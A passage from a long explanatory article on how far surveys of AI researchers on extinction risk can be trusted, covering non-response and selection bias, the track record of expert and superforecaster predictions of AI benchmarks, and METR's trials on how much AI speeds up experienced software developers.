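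But removing enthusiasts from a sample doesn't correct for missing sceptics. Among people who had barely thought about AI risk, those who found the idea plausible may still have been slightly more willing to take a survey on the future of AI than those who found it absurd. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Out of tens of thousands, only twelve used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to take attention away from "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that about 10% of non-respondents might refuse for such reasons, though she doubts the true share is that high. If it were, and if everyone who refused for those reasons were unworried, the worried share would again fall to about 53%.

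### Looking up the people who didn't reply

AI Impacts also took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked them up online. Compared with the average invited author, women were 66% as likely to reply, people in industry 61%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

These gaps matter only where the groups also disagree. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about a tenth of the authors are women, so even if men and women differed by 20 percentage points on some question, weighting women properly would move the overall result by less than one point. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting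 for the missing Asian researchers would therefore make the survey's results slightly more alarming, the opposite of what the critics expect.

lilly was right, then, that the sample contains too few people from industry and too few senior researchers, and this seems to have done little damage. The comparison can't address the more basic complaint. Imagine two male professors at the same university, with the same number of citations, one of whom worries about AI and answers the survey while the other does neither. Nothing in their public records would reveal the problem. A demographic check finds only the bias that goes along with demographics.

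A better test for non-response bias would be to write to a smaller random group and pay them more, as lilly proposed. Grace disagrees with lilly about nearly everything else here, but also lists much higher payments for some respondents among the things AI Impacts could still do. If the offer raised the response rate from 15% to 50% and the median stayed the same, sceptics would have little reason left to doubt the result. If the median fell, the size of the drop would roughly indicate how large the bias had been. The experience of offering $100 in 2022 suggests that the payment might have to be very high.

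Non-response also complicates comparisons between rounds. The forum commenter who defended the survey argued that it distorts trends less than levels, which is true if the same kinds of people don't reply each time. But the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 round, for which Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across the three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with about 47% in 2023. If the people who stopped replying were mostly unworried, that alone could explain the rise. The response rate of worried people, relative to that of others, would only have to be 1.2 times what it was in 2023. This doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, but a four-point change is too small to rule that out.

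### Other samples, other answers

A large sample does not rule out non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2025 and, according to Grace, had around 4,250 respondents, 53% more than ESPAI had in 2023. Their response rate was 4%. If half of those respondents held some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%, a wider range than ESPAI's despite the larger sample. Grace adds that the team chose its own survey population, apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, and didn't report any efforts to measure non-response bias. She is comparing a competitor's work with her own, but the response rate doesn't depend on her interpretation.

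The usual margin of error doesn't help here either, because it covers only chance variation among the people who reply and ignores everyone who doesn't. If the respondents were random samples, the margin would be about 4.5 percentage points for an AAAI survey of 475 researchers and nearly 10 points for the 103 researchers whom the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of those 103, or 23 people, think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists.

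On extinction or permanent disempowerment, the answers vary enormously from one sample to the next.

| Sample | Who they were | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,321 | 5% |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,489 across three wordings | 10% on the main wording |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | People invited to a meeting on existential risk | 59 | 25% |
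| Harvard event, 2026 | Audience at a public talk | 89 | 40–60% band |

The wording differs too. The question for the summit's attendees stopped at 2100, for example, which should have lowered their answers. But the differences are mostly about who answered. The summit's organisers describe their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. About 180 people came to the Harvard talk, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 answered both before and after it. More than half of those 89 worked outside academia, and 15% were retired.

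*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, before the talk began, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two earlier polls had asked the question with the same wording. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. AI advanced in the few years between the polls, but the audience and the undergraduates were in the same town, and the audience's choice to attend an evening talk on human extinction probably explains much of the gap.

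Each of these figures describes the views of one group, and none is an estimate of the risk that could replace ESPAI's 5%. In some of the groups, people formed their opinion before they joined. Suppose that 1,000 students consider the arguments about AI risk and 50 of them conclude that the danger is high. Half of those 50 go to work on preventing it, along with 1% of the other 950. The field then has about 35 members, and more than 70% of them think the danger is high, compared with 5% of the original 1,000 students. This would happen whether the 50 were right or wrong. A median of 25% among specialists in existential risk is therefore a poor guide to what other people would conclude if they studied the subject for as long.

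The same thing happens to AI researchers, in the opposite direction. People who think AI is a dead end don't usually make a career of it, and people who think it will kill everyone may also choose other work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Unlike non-response bias, this would remain even with a 100% response rate. The survey would then accurately record what AI researchers think, including the optimism or complacency that led them into the field.

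### Do conference authors stand in for company staff?

ESPAI reaches few people at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though readers probably imagine such people when newspapers report that "the people building AI" fear it. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because those companies are publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. Someone who trains large models but publishes nothing can't be invited, so offering higher payments wouldn't add them to the sample.

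The matching 5% medians for industry and academia are only slightly reassuring. "Industry" includes people who work on fraud detection at a bank or on film recommendations, and they may know no more about unreleased models than a professor does. Recruiting a panel of specialists doesn't solve the problem either, since only nine of the 272 in the Delphi study worked at a frontier company.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. Both estimates are far above ESPAI's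 2023 median, but Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and the only interviewee from Anthropic had already left the company.

One person's statement can quickly be reported as a group's opinion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make AI systems safe, wrote that he put the chance of extinction within the next ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times reported this in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but the summary at the top of the article attributes Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and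 changes the ten years to "this decade".

These statements from a handful of named people prove that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they don't show whether such people make up 5% or 60% of a company's technical staff. Adding the missing staff to ESPAI would hardly help, because they would be only a few hundred people among some 20,000 authors. Measuring the share would take a separate survey, with names drawn at random from the companies' own staff lists and an outside organisation to keep the answers anonymous. The survey wouldn't need to be large. If 160 out of 200 people replied and half of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all 200 would be between 40% and 60%, whatever the other 40 thought.

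## How accurate have researchers' forecasts of AI progress been?

A well-worded survey that everyone answered would show what researchers believe, but the researchers could all still be wrong about the future. AI Impacts began collecting forecasts in 2016, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with what happened.

Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed are about particular tasks rather than HLMI. Each ESPAI respondent gets a few tasks, such as writing a hit song or wiring a house, and estimates when each will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to.

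### The tasks from 2016

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, assessed whether 32 tasks from the survey were feasible about six and a half years after it. Because a lab may need up to a year to carry out a feasible task, he scored respondents' predictions for the first five and a half years. He estimated that their median answers implied about nine tasks would become feasible within that time. He judged that ten had, and was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15.

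The total was so close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI had advanced faster at writing text and code than respondents expected in 2016, but more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

Levermore gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which became 0.21 after he changed his verdict on two tasks. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25. He calculated that if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times longer, or to arrive 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored between 0.26 and 0.29, so they had the general pace about right.

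Another comparison is less flattering. Nine tasks out of 32 is 28%, and someone who had put 28% on every task would have scored 0.22. The respondents' ideas about *which* tasks would come first therefore gained them very little. They did have some idea of the order, because when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31. But the Brier score punishes confident mistakes heavily, and theirs used up most of what they had gained. (Levermore also rounded many of their probabilities down, which he thinks made the score somewhat worse than they deserved.)

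The score also depends on the verdicts, some of which are debatable. Outsiders can't see what a lab could do within a year if it tried, so Levermore counted only achievements that somebody had made public. One task was to write a school history essay that would get a high mark. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts*, a reader gave an essay by GPT-3.5 "a 5 - maybe a 6", which isn't a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he hadn't looked into it closely.

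He scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, in which respondents named years. The fixed-years questions asked for probabilities by set dates, the earliest of which arrived in 2026, and scoring those answers could change how accurate researchers appear. For writing a Top 40 hit, the median fixed-probabilities answer was ten years for a 50% chance, while the median fixed-years answer was a 27.5% chance within ten years. If the task was feasible by then, the Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.25 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. If it wasn't, they are 0.25 and 0.08.

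### Later rounds

AI Impacts ran its second survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents still thought AI was years away from writing school essays and giving expert-level answers to simple factual questions, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of the 2016 respondents. The table compares forecasts from several rounds with what AI systems have done. Where it gives two dates, Zhang and colleagues ran the later survey.

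| Task | Even chance by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good school history essay | Years after the 2022 survey | GPT-4 in 2023, according to Levermore; disputed for GPT-3.5 |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 (2023 survey) | Probably early: by the end of 2025, AI had beaten an expert baseline on a set of similar problems |
| Build a payment site from scratch | 2028 (2023 survey) | By the end of 2025, AI could fix 81% of the bugs in a standard test, which is a smaller job |
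| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 (2016 survey), 2034 (2019 survey) | Not due |
| Fold laundry | 2033 at the latest (2023 survey) | Not due; robots had progressed more slowly than respondents expected in 2016 |
| Wire a new house | 2040 (2023 survey) | Not due |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 2042 (2023 survey) | Not due; the problems AI has done well on are much tidier than real research |
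| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 (2023 survey) | Probably too late: AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |

Olympiad problems are easier than research problems, and someone already knows the answers. But AI moved from schoolwork to the hardest competition for school pupils within a few years, and it is hard to see why moving from there to research should take another twenty years.

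Changes in researchers' forecasts can also show that their earlier dates were wrong. The forecast date for AI writing a bestseller moved 25 years earlier between the 2016 survey and the one Zhang and colleagues ran three years later, possibly because of advances in language models. Between 2022 and 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise a date in one direction as in the other. If most revisions move dates earlier, the original forecasts were probably too late, although a single year of unexpectedly fast progress could also produce that pattern.

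### Experts and superforecasters

Only researchers answer ESPAI, so it can't show whether anyone else would have forecast better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament does allow that comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament in 2022, and Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The experts came from several fields, so only some of them knew much about AI.

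By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
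| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the people chosen for their forecasting record underestimated it more than the experts did. An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so a good forecaster can sometimes miss one, but the miss is harder to excuse alongside three others in the same direction.

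Over all the questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. One reason may be that experts expected more from technology than superforecasters did, which helped them on AI but hurt them elsewhere. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If experts in other fields are optimistic about their technology too, the AI experts' better record may owe as much to luck as to insight, because the same optimism would have happened to suit a period of unusually fast AI progress.

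Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected when some individual errors cancel, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

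### Forecasts for a single year

A one-year forecast is a fairer test of whether someone understands the current pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares outcomes at the end of 2025 with forecasts from 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest, which found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and respondents were unusually worried about it. They don't represent AI researchers well, but their forecasts are useful here because people with such short timelines might be expected to overestimate progress.

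| At the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
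| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks. They were too slow on Cybench and OSWorld, too fast on bug fixing and nearly exact on the other two. (The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven problems.)

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The published median was nearly exact because it combined the two groups.

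Forecasts were poor for measures other than benchmarks. Forecasters put the companies' revenue at about half the actual figure and expected several times more public concern about technology than there was. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure within the year would still have given only about $19 billion. Some of the people most convinced that AI would soon change the world underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Benchmarks have published past results that anyone can extrapolate, and the forecasters did worse where they had less data of this kind.

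### Too slow or too sure?

A forecast can be too high or too low, claim too much precision, or both. Suppose two people predict a score of 60%, one with a range of 40–80% and the other with a range of 58–62%. If the result is 75%, both predictions were too low, but only the second person was overconfident.

The AI Digest let respondents add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and roughly two in five did so. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for RE-Bench and for bug fixing, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue.

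Cybench is the clearest case of forecasts that were too low but not very overconfident. The median was 20 points too low, but most people who gave a range had allowed for a score that high. On revenue, forecasters were too low and too confident. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%.

That last figure is not good evidence of calibration, because there were only seven results for about 900 ranges. If companies had published slightly worse scores for bug fixing, the same ranges could have looked much better or much worse all at once.

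Forecasts of AI benchmarks have more often been too low than too high, in groups with very different views. The evidence that forecasters were overconfident is weaker. Superforecasters probably were somewhat overconfident when they gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance. But survey respondents who gave a median of 40 years and a wide range would have been wrong about the date without having claimed to be sure of it.

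### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a panel that answers new questions every month, which should eventually produce many more results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as an attempt to track what experts and the public believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Because the same people can answer in different months, FRI can compare their long-range forecasts with the accuracy of their short-range ones.

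Few of the panel's forecasts can be checked yet, but one has already proved wrong. In November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, and models may do worse on later sets, but the best score for 2026 can't be below 33%.

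A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get five or more out of 15 about once in 20 attempts, and because only the best model's score counts, a lucky result from any of several models could raise it. The experts underestimated the score, but it is less certain that they underestimated programming ability by as much.

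METR uses software tasks to estimate how long a task AI models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking for forecasts of this measure on 20 April 2026, the longest time for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

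The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December could still prove right, since the new figure is 3.1 hours. But more than four-fifths of the expected increase had happened within three weeks, leaving over seven months for the rest. Some panellists may have answered after the new figure came out.

The experts' other answer about the same benchmark is harder to defend: the median expert gave an even chance that models would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate models would reach eight hours around September 2027. Perhaps the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, which isn't unreasonable, or perhaps they answered one question by looking at the trend and the other by intuition about when models could handle a full working day. The superforecasters' answer, 2028, is much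 more consistent with their own short-term forecast.

Panellists may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on real questions. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

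Extending past trends in a straight line would have predicted AI progress more accurately than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). AI models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in about a year and a quarter, towards the end of 2026.

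The panel's dates could still turn out to be right, because matching superforecasters isn't the same as beating them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also argues that FRI's comparison favours machines because FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, looking up data helps on many of the questions, and developers can keep submitting systems until one scores well by luck. These are fair objections, and FRI accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human predictions get older. Early in 2026, Good Judgment could also say that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than any AI on questions taken from prediction markets, but by July a system from a company called Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on those questions.

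### When the subject is danger

Forecasts about dangerous abilities have a shorter record, and the AI Digest survey contains some of the few that can be scored. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings went up. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30%, but that rating went up too. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as guessing 50% each time.

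A model reached the higher rating for biological and similar weapons if it could give people with basic scientific training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a threat. Many forecasters argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. However, they misjudged how much a model could help a beginner.

Biology experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake in FRI's 2025 study of AI and biological risk. They predicted that AI would gain a worrying capability after the date when tests showed it already had it. This error is more serious than a late forecast about a hit song, because a government that relied on their dates would have started preparing after the capability had arrived.

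Still, a model can pass a hard test of biological knowledge without enabling a beginner to make anything dangerous in a laboratory. OpenAI's ratings are also its own judgements, and it may raise one as a precaution. The experts underestimated what models could do on tests, but that is weaker evidence about how many attacks there will be.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The same gap is much wider for the extinction question. Anyone's estimate of the risk from advanced AI can be divided into two parts:

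chance of catastrophe = chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

An estimate of AI risk combines the chance that very capable AI is built with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and benchmark forecasts test only the first. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of very capable AI by 2060 at 90%, but one puts the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe at 1% and the other at 30%. Their overall risk estimates are then 0.9% and 27%. They could make the same forecast for every benchmark until 2060, and so get identical Brier scores, despite this thirtyfold difference.

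Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive do affect estimates of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when they had to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. If they now think they underestimated the pace of AI progress, by their own reasoning they should raise their estimate of the risk. But they can't use a benchmark to determine how likely such AI is to cause extinction, and most of the disagreement may be about that.

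The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate forecasters in the tournament held any particular view of long-term risk. It divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of various disasters by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the results don't show that either concerned or unconcerned participants are better forecasters.

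This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is unrelated to views on risk. A noisy measure of skill makes any real connection look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

The accuracy scores may well have low reliability, because they came from 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. On a scale from 0 (pure luck) to 1 (a perfect measure), a reliability of 0.25 would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to an observed correlation of 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone quite often produces a correlation almost that large.

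The AI Digest survey found a similar result in a group that knew more about AI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away if they don't believe the benchmarks measure what matters.

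Another difficulty is that the resolved questions overlap, so their results are not independent. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI results in the tournament table gives 0.20% for the experts and 0.0031% for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, these figures would be the probabilities each group gave to all four occurring, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. That would be a good reason to stop relying on superforecasters on the subject.

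But the four results were closely related, because all of them depended on how quickly companies improved much the same kind of model. If they amount to a single surprise, a fairer figure is the typical ratio for one question, a little under 3 to 1. That ratio is a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight on the pace of AI, but it is far too small to settle a disagreement about extinction in which one side's estimate is many times the other's.

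More benchmarks of the same kind won't help much, because their scores will mostly rise and fall together. Questions about what AI does in the world would be more useful, such as how often models act against instructions or how many serious attacks involve them. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be more evidence in favour of the experts' forecasts about the pace of AI, but it won't settle how dangerous AI is.

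## Can developers tell how much AI speeds up their own work?

A developer who says that AI makes her twice as fast is describing work she has just finished, so her answer should be more accurate than a forecast. But she is comparing the time she spent with the time the same work would have taken without AI, and since she never did the work without AI, she has to guess the second figure.

An experiment can measure how long developers take to do their work with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and also asked the participants to estimate how much AI sped them up.

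### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which METR recruited 16 experienced contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI.

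The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 of the tasks and worked without AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and noted how long each task took, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

METR also described the study in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, and offered them money for accurate predictions of the result.

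| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

For a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but by METR's measurement it took 119. That 39-minute difference is the gap of about 40 percentage points that people quote from this study. Tasks with AI therefore took about one and a half times as long as the developers thought (119/80 ≈ 1.5).

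The 19% needed a correction. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. METR allowed for this by fitting the equation

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The number *b* then compares tasks of equal expected difficulty, and e^*b* − 1 is the proportional change in time. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a *b* of about 0.17.

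Because the study had so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, developers who thought AI had saved them 20% of their time were wrong by 22 percentage points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down by any particular amount.

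### What the developers got right

The measured times were also self-reported, but METR checked them against screen recordings. On tasks that had both, the slowdown was 24% by the reported times and 25% by the recordings. So the developers knew how long they had worked, but misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

The developers could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also knew roughly where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. These subgroups are small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them. Still, the results suggest that a developer who says "AI helps me more with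 tests than with the core of the program" may be right even if her estimate of the overall gain is far off.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain why the overall estimate was so far off. The recordings may help explain it. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. People who judge time by effort might underestimate how long easier work takes.

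That explanation is only a guess, and some developers can like a tool without believing it saves them much time. In a survey of 2,898 engineers reported in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

### Do people always overestimate?

METR knows of no other study that surveyed developers and also tested them in their ordinary work, using the same measure for both. A laboratory trial of Copilot collected both estimated and measured speedups, but its developers instead underestimated their gain. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), developers hired through the freelance website Upwork finished a standard task 56% faster with Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35%.

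The Copilot trial's measurement was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%, so the developers' estimate of 35% could have been correct. The task was also much simpler than those in METR's trial. Everyone built the same basic web server from scratch, whereas METR's developers changed large programs that they knew better than any AI did. But the Copilot result still shows that developers don't always overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

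Comparisons across studies give some support to the suspicion that developers often overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that studies of perceived productivity had more positive results than studies that measured productivity objectively. However, those studies covered different people, tools and tasks, so the pattern doesn't show that individuals overestimated their own gains.

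Logs of what developers do are a cheaper check than a trial, but they may measure the wrong thing. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of survey respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. The accompanying logs seem to agree, as AI users typed 587 more characters with each passing month and non-users only 75 more. But developers can type more without finishing sooner. In METR's trial, they wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, and still took longer. (That 47% could be chance.)

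### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR's 2025 slowdown is not evidence about current tools, because the developers were using models from early 2025. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR tried to test this in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

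This time AI seemed to help. In results METR (2026) published in February, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). AI may still have made no difference in either group, and METR doesn't trust either result because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand.

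When developers don't submit the tasks where AI helps most, METR underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save her one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, or 30 hours out of 100. She doesn't want to do those four by hand, so she doesn't submit them. METR then measures a saving of six hours out of 60, which is 10% instead of 30%. The same non-response bias arises when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

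This reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial partly supports this. But it also showed that their expectations can be much too high. The developers who refused to take part expected a lot from AI, but that doesn't prove they were gaining much from it. The true speed-up is probably larger than METR's estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

One outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing data by giving the missing tasks as much weight as the observed ones and making a similar adjustment for missing developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the estimate illustrates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

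The experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken.

METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with the participants, though the first trial gave it reason to doubt that kind of evidence.

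### Faster at what?

Even an accurate answer to "how much faster are you?" can be misleading, because people do different work once they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual research, where AI doesn't help, and four hours using AI to build a dashboard for her data, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 1.9 times as fast.

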